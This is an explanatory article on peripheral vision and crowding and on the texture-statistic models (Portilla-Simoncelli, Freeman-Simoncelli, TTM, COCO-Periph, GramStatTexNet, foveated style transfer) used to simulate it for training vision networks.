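# Training vision networks on simulated peripheral vision: texture transforms and their effect on robustness to occlusion and clutter

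## What peripheral vision loses and why researchers compare it to texture

Peripheral vision, or vision away from the point of gaze, covers almost the whole visual field but keeps less of the image than central vision does. People can usually tell what sort of thing lies off to one side, but not exactly where each edge and stroke is. Many vision scientists think this loss resembles the way people see texture, and some have written programs that apply a similar loss to photographs. Other researchers train neural networks on the altered photographs to imitate human sight, or in the hope that the networks will perform better when something covers an object, when other objects surround it, or when the image itself changes.

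### The centre of gaze and the rest of the field

The fovea is the small central part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Rosenholtz (2016), in *Capabilities and Limitations of Peripheral Vision*, says it covers about the central 1.7° of the visual field, roughly the area of a thumbnail at arm's length. Up to 99.9% of the field lies outside it. Eccentricity is how far something is from the point of gaze, measured in degrees of visual angle.

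Clark, Prahalad and Poletti (2026) explain in *Distinct eccentricity-driven dynamics in foveal and extrafoveal visual crowding* that each cone (a receptor for colour and detail) at the very centre of the retina has its own connection towards the brain, whereas further out many receptors feed a single output cell. The primary visual cortex, V1, also devotes far more tissue to each degree of the fovea than to each degree of the periphery. Each visual neuron responds to one patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and these patches widen with eccentricity. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) note in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that receptive fields also widen from V1 to the later areas V2 and V4. A neuron that serves the far periphery therefore combines signals from a much larger area than one that serves the fovea.

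Acuity, the ability to resolve fine detail, is only modestly worse in the periphery than at the centre of gaze. One common approximation, which Rosenholtz quotes, is that a pattern at eccentricity *E* must be 0.27*E* + 1 times its foveal size to occupy the same amount of V1. At 10° the factor is 3.7, but foveal acuity is so much finer than most tasks need that details nearly four times as large are still small. Keshvari and Rosenholtz (2016) note in *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding* that if acuity were the only limit, a person could read a whole page of 12-point text without moving their eyes. Nobody can, so peripheral vision must lose more than fine detail.

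### Crowding

Peripheral vision loses information mostly through crowding, the failure to identify an object because other objects are near it, even though it is recognisable when alone. *A summary-statistic representation in peripheral vision explains visual crowding* (Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz, 2009) demonstrates this with a letter G. The display below shows the same effect to a reader who keeps both eyes on the plus sign in each row.

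```
G                   +                 K G R

G                   +         K         G         R
```

In both rows, the two Gs are equally far from the plus sign. The G on the left has no letters near it and is easy to read. In the top row, the G on the right has close neighbours, called flankers, and most people find it hard to read. They may see the letters in the wrong order, or see letter-like shapes that combine parts of several letters. In the bottom row, the flankers are farther away and the G is readable again.

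The critical spacing is the distance at which flankers stop interfering. In 1970 Herman Bouma observed that it is roughly half the target's eccentricity, which is now called Bouma's rule. The critical spacing is about 5° for a letter 10° from the point of gaze, and about 10° for a letter at 20°. In the display, the right-hand G is 20 character widths from the plus sign, so its critical spacing is about 10 widths. The flankers in the top row are 2 widths away and those in the bottom row are 10.

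Critical spacing is only roughly half the eccentricity. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, points out that Bouma measured the empty space between letters, so that *d* = 0.5*φ*, where *d* is the critical spacing and *φ* the eccentricity. Most researchers now measure from centre to centre, which adds one letter width *w* and gives *d* = 0.5*φ* + *w*. Without *w*, this second formula would put target and flanker in the same place at the centre of gaze. The factor of 0.5 also varies with the task, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

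Later measurements support Bouma's claim that crowding distance grows linearly with eccentricity better than they support his factor of one half. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, measured 13 crowding distances in each observer, and a linear fit against eccentricity explained 82% of the variance in the logarithms of those distances. After they corrected for differences in method, the slope to the right of the point of gaze was 0.24 in their own data, 0.35 in Bouma's, and 0.30 on average across five modern studies, so one half is somewhat high. Flankers on the line that runs from the point of gaze through the target interfere at nearly twice the distance of flankers placed at right angles to it. Crowding also occurs at the centre of vision. Clark and colleagues found that it grows with eccentricity even inside the central degree,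 though with a slope about 3.5 times shallower than further out.

### Why blur is not enough

The two Gs in the top row have the same size and eccentricity, so a loss of resolution severe enough to make the right-hand G illegible would make the left-hand one illegible too.

Smearing from blur cannot explain why only the G with flankers is harmed, because flankers interfere from too far away. Kurzawski and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the acuity limit doubles by 2.72° from the centre and the crowding limit by only 0.45°. If both grow linearly, then at 10° the smallest readable letter is about 4.7 times its foveal size, while the critical spacing is about 23 times its foveal value. Their observers could read an isolated letter 0.07° wide at the centre, which scales to about a third of a degree at 10°. Yet even the lowest of the slopes above puts the critical spacing there at 2.4°.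 Blur mild enough to leave such a small letter readable cannot smear flankers into a target two degrees away.

Balas and colleagues describe crowded letters as sharp, letter-like forms whose strokes seem to have moved to the wrong letters. This differs from blur, which removes fine detail but leaves everything roughly in place, so that a distant picket fence fades into an even grey band. With crowding, the vertical edges of the pickets stay sharp, but information about where each picket stands is lost.

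Blur still accounts for some of what peripheral vision loses. In *Modelling information loss in the periphery*, Yatikci, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) studied the Honeycomb illusion, in which short lines that are visible at the centre of gaze disappear further out while the grid behind them remains. They fitted a blur model to the reports of 20 observers, and it captured much of the disappearance. With the same settings, the model failed to account for how people search for an item that stands out from its neighbours. A simulation of the periphery that only lowers resolution will therefore match some human failures and miss others, including those that clutter causes.

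### The summary-statistic hypothesis

In 1976 Jerome Lettvin wrote that a letter among other letters in the periphery "only seems to have a 'statistical' existence". People see everyday textures in this way. A person looking at gravel notices the size, colour and roughness of the stones but not the position of each one. In 2001 Parkes and colleagues tested a version of this idea using small striped patches that crowded one another, and found that the average tilt of the patches predicted what observers reported about the tilt of the targets.

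Balas and colleagues extended the proposal to arbitrary images. According to their summary-statistic hypothesis, the visual system first measures local features such as edges of various orientations and sizes, much as V1 does. It then keeps only summary statistics of those measurements (averages, variances and correlations) over each local patch of the visual field, called a pooling region. From these statistics, one can easily tell that a region contains vertical strokes but, except in trivial cases, cannot tell where in the region they are.

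Pooling regions grow with eccentricity, as receptive fields do. The scaling factor is the diameter of a pooling region divided by its eccentricity. With a scaling factor of 0.5, a region 10° from the point of gaze is 5° across and a region at 20° is 10° across. Bouma's rule follows from this geometry, because two letters can share a region only if they are closer together than its diameter. The regions covering the isolated G contain no other letters, and the statistics of a G on an empty background specify the letter fairly well. In the top row of the display, the same regions also include K and R, so the statistics describe strokes from all three letters, and many other arrangements of strokes would match them equally well.

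On this account, crowding is a drawback of compression, since a few statistics need far less capacity than a full map of the image. Pooling may also help with recognising kinds of texture. In the simulations in *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision*, responses from small pooling regions varied strongly between samples of the same texture. This variation makes the samples easier to tell apart but harder to recognise as the same kind of texture. Larger regions favour recognising the kind over telling samples apart.

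*Flexible contextual modulation of naturalistic texture perception in peripheral vision* describes the hypothesis as the most influential model of peripheral processing, but it has known problems. For example, simple local pooling does not explain why extra flankers sometimes relieve crowding, according to *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?*.

Lists of statistics are hard to judge by eye, so researchers turn them back into pictures. A program measures the statistics that a model of peripheral vision uses to describe an original image, then adjusts random noise until it has the same statistics. Balas and colleagues named the resulting image a mongrel. Any detail that varies between mongrels of the same original is information that the model discards.

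Metamers are images that differ physically but that an observer or a model cannot tell apart. The term comes from the study of colour, where a mixture of several wavelengths can look identical to light of a single wavelength. In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) distinguish model metamers, for which a model gives identical outputs, from perceptual metamers, which a person cannot tell apart. A mongrel is constructed to be, to a close approximation, a model metamer of its original. Only an experiment can show whether it is also a perceptual metamer, and the answer depends heavily on the scaling factor. As the factor shrinks towards zero, the synthesised image has to match the original pixel by pixel, so any pooling model will produce perceptual metamers.

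### Networks, robustness and two separate aims

A convolutional network is a program that turns an image into an answer, such as a score for each of a thousand object categories, through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters, which are grids of numbers a few pixels wide, across its input. At every position, it multiplies the numbers in the filter by the values underneath, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative sums to zero. The output is a set of maps that show where each filter's pattern occurs. The next layer takes those maps as its input, so deeper filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Training starts with random numbers in the filters, compares the network's answers with the correct labels for many images, and changes the numbers slightly each time to reduce the error.

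Units in deeper layers of a convolutional network respond to larger patches of the image, much as neurons in V4 do compared with those in V1. But an ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it has no fovea or periphery. To give it both, researchers can redesign the network or, more simply, transform the input images.

A network is robust to a particular change in its images if the change reduces its accuracy only slightly. Occlusion hides part of the object, while clutter places other objects near it but leaves it in full view. Changes in image statistics, such as added noise, blur or shifted colours, alter the pattern of pixel values without moving the objects. Robustness to one of these changes does not guarantee robustness to another. The size of a drop in accuracy can also mislead when networks start at different levels. If occlusion takes one network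 from 90% correct to 60% and another from 70% to 60%, the second loses less accuracy but is no better at recognising occluded objects.

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2024), in *COCO-Periph*, give two reasons for simulating peripheral vision in networks. One is to predict human performance. For example, a program that estimates whether a driver will notice a roadside hazard has to miss the hazards the driver would miss. The other is to make networks more robust. Peripheral vision supports many tasks despite losing a lot of information, and its strategy, which presumably evolved for that purpose, might also help networks. This second reason rests on a conjecture about what evolution achieved, which needs to be tested separately.

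Imitating human peripheral vision and making a network robust are separate aims, and in clutter they conflict. Because crowding is a human weakness, a faithful model of the periphery must fail to identify the G between its flankers, whereas a network that is robust to clutter must identify it. A distortion that looks nothing like human vision might also make a network more robust, because varied training images make it less reliant on details that are easily lost. Harrington and colleagues found a gap between the two aims when they trained an object detector, a network that locates objects in a scene, on photographs transformed to imitate the periphery. The detector's performance moved closer to that of people and it became slightly more robust to corrupted images, but its sensitivity to clutter still differed noticeably from theirs.

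## Computing a peripheral image by matching texture statistics

To predict human performance or make a network more robust, researchers first need a program that turns a photograph into an image with roughly the information that peripheral vision keeps. The best-tested programs are based on a method for copying textures. In *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) measured 710 statistics of a greyscale texture and then generated new images with the same statistics. Models of peripheral vision apply this procedure to many small patches of a photograph.

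### Filtering the image

The program begins with a steerable pyramid, a fixed set of filters that respond to lines and edges of particular sizes and orientations. Portilla and Simoncelli used four orientations and four sizes, or scales. The program first sets aside the finest detail and filters the rest at the four orientations. It then blurs the rest, halves its width and height, and runs the same four filters on the smaller copy, where each filter spans twice the distance in the scene. After four rounds it has 16 oriented images, plus the finest detail and a small blurred remainder. The program can rebuild the original from these 18 images without loss.

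Each oriented filter is a pair. One member responds best to lines and the other to edges, where light meets dark. If their responses at some position are *a* and *b*, the magnitude √(*a*² + *b*²) measures the strength of the contour there, whatever its type. The phase, which is the balance between *a* and *b*, gives the type. A light line on a dark background has a phase of 0, a dark line on a light background has a phase of π, and an edge has a phase of π/2 or −π/2, depending on which side is lighter.

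### The 710 statistics

The program next averages various quantities over the image. This is where it discards position.

| Group | What the program measures | Number | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals | The range and distribution of pixel values, in the image and in its blurred copies | 17 | The mix of light and dark tones is wrong |
| Autocorrelations | How closely each blurred copy matches itself after a shift of up to three pixels | 125 | Repeating patterns and long-range structure break up |
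| Magnitude correlations | How contour strength varies together across neighbouring positions, orientations and scales | 472 | Strong contrasts no longer line up along edges |
| Phase correlations | How the type of contour at one scale relates to the type at the next | 96 | Shadows lose their structure and surfaces look flat |

To correlate two orientations, for example, the program multiplies their magnitudes at every position and averages the products. In a herringbone weave, the two diagonal directions occupy different stripes, so one magnitude is low where the other is high, and the average product is small. This average describes the weave but does not specify where any stripe is.

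Phase needs an extra step, because it changes twice as fast across a contour at the finer scale as at the coarser one. If *f* and *c* are the fine and coarse responses at the same position, written as complex numbers, the program averages

$$\frac{c^2 f^*}{|c|}$$

where *f*\* is the complex conjugate of *f*. Squaring *c* doubles its phase, which makes the two scales comparable, and dividing by |*c*| restores its original magnitude.

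Portilla and Simoncelli arrived at this list by trial and error. They started with correlations only, synthesised a large library of textures, looked for the feature most obviously missing from the worst results, and added a statistic to capture it. They then checked that each older statistic was still necessary for at least one texture. They judged all the matches between synthesised and original textures informally, by eye. If a synthesised image shares every statistic with the original but looks different, the list is almost certainly incomplete. A good match is weaker evidence that the list is complete, since some other texture might still fail.

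The method still failed on some textures. It turned straight bars at many orientations into curved segments, and ellipses into curves that did not close. Bars in several shades of grey lost their abrupt ends, and flat grey polygons gained bright or dark outlines. Portilla and Simoncelli attributed part of the problem to the lack of a statistic for the end points of lines. The outlines appeared because edge phases average to zero when a texture contains as many light-to-dark edges as dark-to-light ones, so the statistics no longer distinguish edges from lines.

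### Pooling regions

When Portilla and Simoncelli gave their program a photograph of a face, it returned convincing pieces of a face in a jumbled arrangement. Peripheral vision does not jumble a scene on that scale. Models of it therefore compute the statistics separately in many overlapping pooling regions, which keeps the overall layout and loses position only within each region. In symbols, statistic *k* in region *r* of an image *x* is

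$$S_{k,r}(x)=\sum_p w_r(p)\,q_k(x,p)$$

where *p* runs over positions, *q* is the quantity to average (such as the product of two magnitudes), and *w* is a set of weights that fade out towards the edge of the region and add up to 1.

The size of the regions determines how far features can move. With a scaling factor of 0.5 and 16 pixels per degree of visual angle, a region 10° from the point of gaze is 5°, or 80 pixels, across, and one at 20° is 160 pixels across. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, the larger region spans a quarter of the width, so a whole face might fit inside it and be scrambled.

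The number of statistics per region stays the same as the region's area grows. A circle 80 pixels across contains about 5,000 pixels, so 710 statistics is one for every 7 pixels. At 160 pixels across, there is one for every 28. Within about 4° of the point of gaze, a region contains fewer pixels than statistics, which leaves the program little freedom to rearrange the pixels. Overlap between regions reduces that freedom further, because each pixel contributes to several regions.

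### Adjusting noise until the statistics match

To make the peripheral image, the program searches for an image *x* whose statistics equal those of the original photograph *x*₀. A loss measures how far it still has to go:

$$L(x)=\sum_r\sum_k\left[S_{k,r}(x)-S_{k,r}(x_0)\right]^2$$

The search starts from random noise. At each step, the program calculates how a slight change in each pixel would alter *L*, then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers *L*. When *L* reaches zero, *x* is a model metamer of the photograph.

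Portilla and Simoncelli used an older method with the same goal. Their program corrects one group of statistics at a time, from coarse scales to fine ones, changing the image as little as possible. Each correction disturbs the statistics already set, so the program runs the full cycle about 50 times. In 2000, this took 20 minutes for a texture of 256 by 256 pixels.

The starting noise determines which of the many possible images the program finds. Different noise produces the same kinds of strokes in different places. If the program started from the photograph itself, the loss would already be zero and it would return the photograph. Each mongrel is one member of what Balas and colleagues call an equivalence class, the set of all images that a model represents identically. A single mongrel can mislead, since a letter may be recognizable in one and not in the next. Several mongrels give a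 better idea of what the model keeps, but they are still a biased sample because, as Portilla and Simoncelli point out, the search method also influences which members the program finds.

There is no proof that the search will always succeed. Portilla and Simoncelli report that theirs came close to a full match on all of the hundreds of textures they tried, but larger problems with many regions can fail. An unfinished image may keep some of the grain of the starting noise, or show seams and patterns that are not in the photograph, and a network may learn to use these flaws as features. Measuring the statistics of the final image helps identify the problem. If they still differ from the target, the search has failed and the image reveals little about the model. If they match but the image looks wrong to a person who views it peripherally, the fault lies in the choice of statistics or pooling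 regions.

### The Freeman-Simoncelli model and TTM

Two models apply these statistics across the whole visual field. Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli published theirs in 2011 to find out which area of the brain discards the information. In *Supplementary Information for Metamers of the Ventral Stream*, they describe spacing the pooling regions evenly in angle around the point of gaze and in the logarithm of eccentricity, so the regions grow in proportion to eccentricity and keep the same shape. Each region has a flat top and smooth edges, and neighbours overlap by about 50%. The weights at every point sum to the same constant, so no part of the image counts for more than another.

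They also built a simpler model that keeps only the average squared response of each filter. Its images have the right amount of contour at each size and orientation, but the model doesn't constrain how those contours combine into corners or sharp edges. With the same pooling regions, matching fewer statistics therefore allows much more distortion.

The texture tiling model (TTM), from Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues, also computes Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics in overlapping regions that grow linearly with eccentricity. It is meant mainly to predict how well people perform tasks, and researchers have tested it against human observers on more tasks than any comparable model. Harrington and colleagues describe the two models as very similar. They differ mostly in implementation. For example, TTM matches its regions in a fixed order that spirals from the point of gaze to the edge of the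 image and back, and the two programs handle colour differently.

Both TTM and the Freeman-Simoncelli model are slow. Harrington and colleagues report that one TTM image takes more than five hours to compute, and about six on a single processor core. The Freeman-Simoncelli model also takes around six hours, for an image of only 512 by 512 pixels. Training a network requires many thousands of images, and each foveated image is valid for only one point of gaze, so it must be computed again if the gaze moves.

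### Uniform TTM and COCO-Periph

Harrington and colleagues avoided the second problem by making every pooling region the same size. Their uniform TTM treats the entire image as if it lay at a single eccentricity, such as 15° from the point of gaze. No viewer could see a scene this way, but the result does not depend on where anyone is looking. The regions overlap by 60% and sit on a diamond-shaped grid, to stay close to the original TTM.

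TTM's spiral search order suits regions that grow outwards, but it left visible artefacts when all the regions were the same size. Visiting the regions in random order removed the artefacts. The statistics and regions were the same in both cases, so the artefacts came entirely from the search order.

A uniform image takes two to three hours to compute on one core, about half as long as an ordinary TTM image. Images for small eccentricities take longest because they contain the most regions.

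Once these images exist, a program can assemble a foveated image for any point of gaze in 50 milliseconds. It copies a disc from the original photograph for the fovea, surrounds it with successive rings from the 5°, 10°, 15° and 20° images, and blends the borders. Each ring is centred on the eccentricity it represents, so the 5° ring runs from roughly 2.5° to 7.5°. Pooling size therefore grows in steps instead of smoothly. With a scaling factor of 0.5, pooling regions near the inner border of the 5° ring are about twice as wide as they should be, and those near the outer border are a third too narrow. For many purposes these errors are acceptable, because the method is fast enough to choose a new point of gaze every time a network processes an image.

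Harrington and colleagues ran uniform TTM on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled and outlined the objects. The resulting dataset, COCO-Periph, covers four eccentricities at 16 pixels per degree and includes all of COCO's 2017 validation and test images. Of the 118,000 training images, it has more than 74,000 at 5°, 117,000 at 10°, nearly all at 15°, and 97,000 at 20°.

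Computing COCO-Periph reportedly took over six months. At two hours each, the roughly 406,000 training images alone would need over 800,000 hours on one core, or about 93 years, so the six months must refer to many processors running in parallel. The long computing time also limits the dataset's variety. COCO-Periph has at most one version of each training photograph per eccentricity, so a network trained repeatedly on a photograph at that eccentricity gets the same scramble every time.

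COCO-Periph keeps the original labels and outlines, although an object can move by up to about the width of a pooling region. In the 20° images, an object may therefore lie partly outside its outline. Anyone who trains or scores a detector on these images has to allow for this shift. When Harrington and colleagues compared detectors with people, they did so by widening each outline by half a pooling region.

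### A version for graphics processors

In *Efficient Dataflow Modeling of Peripheral Encoding in the Human Visual System*, Brown, DuTell and colleagues (2021) rewrote the procedure to make it run faster. They used PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). PyTorch ordinarily adjusts a network's filters while the training images stay fixed, but here it adjusts the image's pixels and leaves the filters fixed. Since PyTorch calculates the gradients automatically, a researcher can add or remove a statistic without working out a new correction rule by hand.

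They used this freedom to revise the list. They dropped all the autocorrelations (525 of the original 710 statistics), including those of the magnitudes, because they had little visible effect in early tests. They used six scales and six orientations instead of four of each. They also added statistics for the places where lines end or bend, which Portilla and Simoncelli had found missing from their own list. To compute one, the program shifts a magnitude image a short way along the filter's orientation, subtracts it from the unshifted version and squares the difference. The two images cancel along a straight contour but not where it stops or turns. With the extra orientations and the new statistics, the program reproduced the curved edges of leaves much better, but its version of a smooth yellow pepper in the same picture hardly changed. The final list has about 300 statistics for greyscale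 images and 1,000 for colour.

Because regions grow with eccentricity, the program first warps the image so that one axis is the angle around the point of gaze and the other is the logarithm of eccentricity. With a scaling factor of 0.5, a region centred at 10° runs from 7.5° to 12.5° and one at 20° runs from 15° to 25°. The outer limit is five thirds of the inner limit in both cases, so both regions have the same width on the logarithmic axis. The program can then process all regions the same way, which suits a GPU, and it reverses the warp at the end.

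Neighbouring regions in this version are a quarter of a diameter apart, compared with three quarters in the Freeman-Simoncelli model, so the same area holds about nine times as many regions. Brown and colleagues chose the dense layout because nobody knows where a particular viewer's pooling regions begin and end, though they suspect that fewer regions would be enough.

They synthesised 400 colour images of 1920 by 1080 pixels in 23 hours on one GPU, or about three and a half minutes each. They estimated that the older method would have needed up to 100 days for 400 greyscale images with less than a sixth as many pixels. This compares a GPU with ordinary processors, so the better algorithm accounts for only part of the speedup. Three and a half minutes per image is still far too slow to generate new images while a network trains.

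People could tell some synthesised textures from the originals but not others, and the difference did not seem to depend on the remaining loss, which measures how closely the statistics matched. Brown and colleagues concluded that people can see some properties of textures in the periphery that the statistics do not capture.

### GramStatTexNet and the missing correlations

In the models so far, people chose the statistics by hand. DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *GramStatTexNet*, instead correlate everything with everything. Their program splits a colour image into 240 filtered images. Of these, 216 are oriented, for three colour channels, four orientations, six scales and three kinds of response (the two members of each filter pair and their magnitude). The other 24 contain the finest detail and blurred copies. The program multiplies every two filtered images position by position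 and averages the result:

$$G_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Here *F* is a filtered image and *P* is the number of positions. The table of all these averages is called a Gram matrix. Counting each pair once, and each image with itself, gives 240 × 241 / 2 = 28,920 correlations. Nine statistics of the colour channels bring the total to 28,929.

The idea of matching Gram matrices comes from Leon Gatys and colleagues, who in 2015 synthesised textures using Gram matrices from VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Their method uses about 852,000 statistics, roughly 30 times as many as GramStatTexNet, while the colour version of Portilla and Simoncelli's program uses about 8,400. The VGG-19 statistics are hard to interpret individually, but each statistic in GramStatTexNet has a plain description, such as the correlation between fine vertical contours and coarse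 horizontal ones.

DuTell and colleagues compared the methods on 141 textures from 47 categories, using nine automatic measures of image similarity. GramStatTexNet scored better than the classical program in 30 to 46 categories, depending on the measure. It scored better than the Gatys method in 32 to 46 categories on the six conventional measures, but in no more than 9 on the three that rely on trained networks, some of which share features with VGG. Neither result is strong evidence. Most of the conventional measures compare two images position by position, whereas a synthesised texture is supposed to have its details in different places. On one such measure, where identical images score 1, GramStatTexNet averaged 0.12 over 11 textures and the Gatys method 0.05.

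DuTell and colleagues sorted the correlations into families by which properties differ between the two filtered images, then removed some statistics to see what the images lost. The classical statistics mostly compare images that differ in one property, such as two orientations at the same scale. When the program matched only the 1,758 statistics closest to this classical pattern, the results kept just the coarse character of each texture. Most of the useful information seemed to lie in pairs that differ in several properties at once, which the classical list omits. The statistics were also highly redundant. The largest family, with 15,336 correlations, could not produce a good texture alone, but removing it did little visible harm. The images were clearly spoiled only when the 5,247 correlations between an unoriented image and another type were removed.

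DuTell and colleagues infer that the classical approach captures only a fraction of what makes up a texture. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the 1,758 statistics are not a full substitute for the classical list. Most of the classical statistics compare a filtered image with a shifted copy of itself, and none of the GramStatTexNet families includes such comparisons. The complete classical program performs respectably, with an average score of 0.36 over the 11 textures on DISTS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better. GramStatTexNet averaged 0.29 and the Gatys method 0.21.

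Random selection gives better evidence for the value of mixed pairs. Some textures still came out acceptably with only 1,000 correlations drawn at random from the full set. About 94% of the full set lies outside the classical families, so most of the 1,000 were mixed pairs. The number of correlations cannot explain the acceptable results, because the classical group is larger, with 1,758.

DuTell and colleagues trained a small network layer to recognise which image crops came from the same texture, then ranked the statistics by how heavily the layer relied on them. Matching the top 5,000 gave acceptable images, but matching 5,000 chosen at random gave better ones. The statistics that best distinguish textures come from a few families, so matching only those leaves other aspects of the image unconstrained.

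In tests with five starting noise images for each of 11 textures, quality depended far more on the texture than on the noise, although polka dots varied noticeably between runs. Size also had a large effect. With the number of statistics fixed, LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, rose from 0.32 for textures 64 pixels wide to 0.60 for textures 512 pixels wide. Images less than about 98 pixels wide have fewer colour values than there are statistics to match.

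A model of peripheral vision is supposed to discard information, but the full set of correlations can take more numbers than the image itself. DuTell and colleagues made a foveated version with 115 pooling regions, which needed 3.3 million correlations to describe a photograph of 1.2 million values. Keeping 5,000 correlations per region reduced the total to 575,000, and the synthesized image still looked good. Foveated synthesis took two to four hours on a powerful GPU, so it lost most of the speed that Brown and colleagues had gained.

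Matching more statistics makes a better copy of a texture, but a peripheral model also has to discard the information that people lose in peripheral vision. Brown and colleagues note that textures synthesised from deep-network statistics look much better than those synthesised from classical statistics when a person looks straight at them, but about the same in the periphery. The extra correlations in GramStatTexNet may likewise make little visible difference in the periphery. DuTell and colleagues ran no tests with human observers, so nobody yet knows whether peripheral vision preserves these correlations.

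## Faster transforms that use a trained network

A trained network avoids the slow search that optimisation repeats for every image. Its filters stay fixed after training, so it can turn a photograph into a peripheral image in a single pass, which takes about a second or less. Two such networks appeared in 2017. One adapts style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of a painting, and the other was trained to imitate the output of TTM.

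### Giving noise the statistics of a photograph

The first network is the foveated texture transform, which Deza, Jonnalagadda and Eckstein presented in *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017). Its first stage is an encoder, made from the early layers of the object-recognition network VGG-19, that turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 512 channels. Each channel is a map of 64 by 64 values showing how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each place. The transform also encodes a patch of random noise, after matching the noise's overall mean and variance to those of the image.

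Next, the program changes the noise features so that they have the photograph's statistics. It does this with adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which comes from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. For one channel in one pooling region, let *x* be the noise values and *y* the photograph's values. Then

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

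where *μ* is the mean over the region and *σ* the standard deviation. The fraction gives the noise a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rest of the formula gives it the photograph's values instead. If the channel responds to short diagonal strokes, the adjusted noise contains about as much diagonal stroke as the photograph does, but in different places.

Pure texture would destroy too much, so the program mixes the adjusted noise with the original features. In region *i*, with photograph features *C* and noise features *N*, the result is

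$$T_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,C_i+\alpha_i\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(N_i,C_i)$$

The coefficient *α* runs from 0, which leaves the features alone, to 1, which replaces them with texture. Suppose a region covers only four positions and *α* is 0.5. One channel might then look like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 9 | 15 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
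| Noise | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise after AdaIN | 13 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Mixture | 11 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 3.5 |

At position 1, for example, the noise value 3 is one standard deviation above its mean, so AdaIN turns it into 8 + 5 = 13. Mixing this equally with the photograph's 9 gives 11. The strongest response moves from position 2 in the photograph to position 1 in the mixture.

The mixture has the right mean but too small a standard deviation, because two unrelated patterns partly cancel when added. The variance falls to (1 − *α*)² + *α*² of its original value, which is half when *α* is 0.5. Only the pure photograph and the pure texture match both statistics exactly.

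AdaIN also doesn't match the correlations between channels. It describes a region with 512 means and 512 standard deviations, and including the correlation between every pair of channels would add about 131,000 numbers. AdaIN only shifts and scales each channel, so the noise has the same correlations after the adjustment as before. Huang and Belongie acknowledge that AdaIN aligns only the most basic statistics and suggest that matching correlations might improve the results. In the foveated texture transform, any of the image's correlations that remain come from the original features mixed with the adjusted noise.

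Finally, a decoder network turns the combined features of all the regions back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained theirs on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. They passed its output through the encoder again and penalised any difference from the intended features, and any difference from the painting in the features' means and standard deviations in four layers. Because the decoder has learned to reverse the encoder, it can produce an image without a search. Deza and colleagues used this decoder and added another network, trained on crops from 100 images, to clean up small flaws in its output.

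### Choosing the mixing coefficient

The Freeman-Simoncelli model has one adjustable number, the scaling factor. The foveated texture transform also needs a value of *α* for every region. Ideally, each would be the largest value whose effect people don't notice, but measuring them all would be impractical. The five scaling factors that Deza and colleagues used give 803 regions in total. Testing each region with ten photographs, 20 values of *α* and 30 repetitions would take nearly five million trials per observer.

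They calibrated *α* against older synthetic images instead. SSIM (structural similarity) is an automatic measure that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and scores identical images as 1. For each ring of pooling regions around the point of gaze, they looked for the *α* at which their image differed from its reference by as much, according to SSIM, as a Freeman-Simoncelli image differed from its original. They did this for ten photographs at scaling factors from 0.3 to 0.7, and the best values followed a smooth curve:

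$$\alpha=-1+\frac{2}{1+e^{-dz}}$$

Here *z* is the radius of the region and *d* sets how quickly the distortion increases. The fitted values of *d* for the five scaling factors lay between 1.20 and 1.36 and did not differ significantly, so they adopted one curve with *d* = 1.281. If *z* is in degrees, like the other sizes in the model, and the scaling factor is 0.5, a region 4° from the point of gaze has a radius of 1° and an *α* of 0.57. At 10° the radius is 2.5° and *α* is 0.92, so the region is almost entirely texture.

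The reference in this comparison was a copy of the original photograph that had passed through the encoder and decoder with *α* set to 0. When Deza and colleagues used the original photograph instead, the best *α* was 0, presumably because encoding and decoding had already changed the image so much that no texture could be added within the limit set by SSIM.

SSIM is an odd choice for this purpose, because it compares images position by position and a peripheral transform is supposed to move things. An image whose details have moved can get the same score as one whose details are gone. The result also depends on the measure, since the curve rose more slowly with two relatives of SSIM, which would give weaker distortion everywhere. The same curve is also used for all images, although people notice the distortion at a lower *α* in regions with distinct objects than in regions of sky or grass.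 The curve therefore gives a reasonable average strength, but it does not measure what people lose in the periphery.

### Speed and the test with observers

The transform takes about a second per image, while the Freeman-Simoncelli model takes six hours, or roughly a day for a colour image. Deza and colleagues describe this as a thousandfold speedup, although six hours is more than 20,000 seconds. The transform also scrambles an image differently each time it uses fresh noise, so a network could train on many versions of one photograph, whereas COCO-Periph has only one version at each eccentricity.

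Deza and colleagues tested whether people notice the distortion by showing three observers the same ten photographs used for calibration. The images were 26° wide, and an eye tracker checked that the observers kept looking at the centre. In each trial, an observer saw two different images and then a third, and had to say which of the first two it matched. Each observer completed 3,000 trials. The team used the answers to estimate the critical scaling factor, the largest at which people still cannot tell the images apart.

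The critical scaling factor was 0.51 when both images came from the transform and about 0.25 when one was the reference. The second comparison is more demanding, since two synthetic images may look alike because both have lost the same information. Wallis and colleagues pointed out that a model could pass the first test by turning every photograph into white noise.

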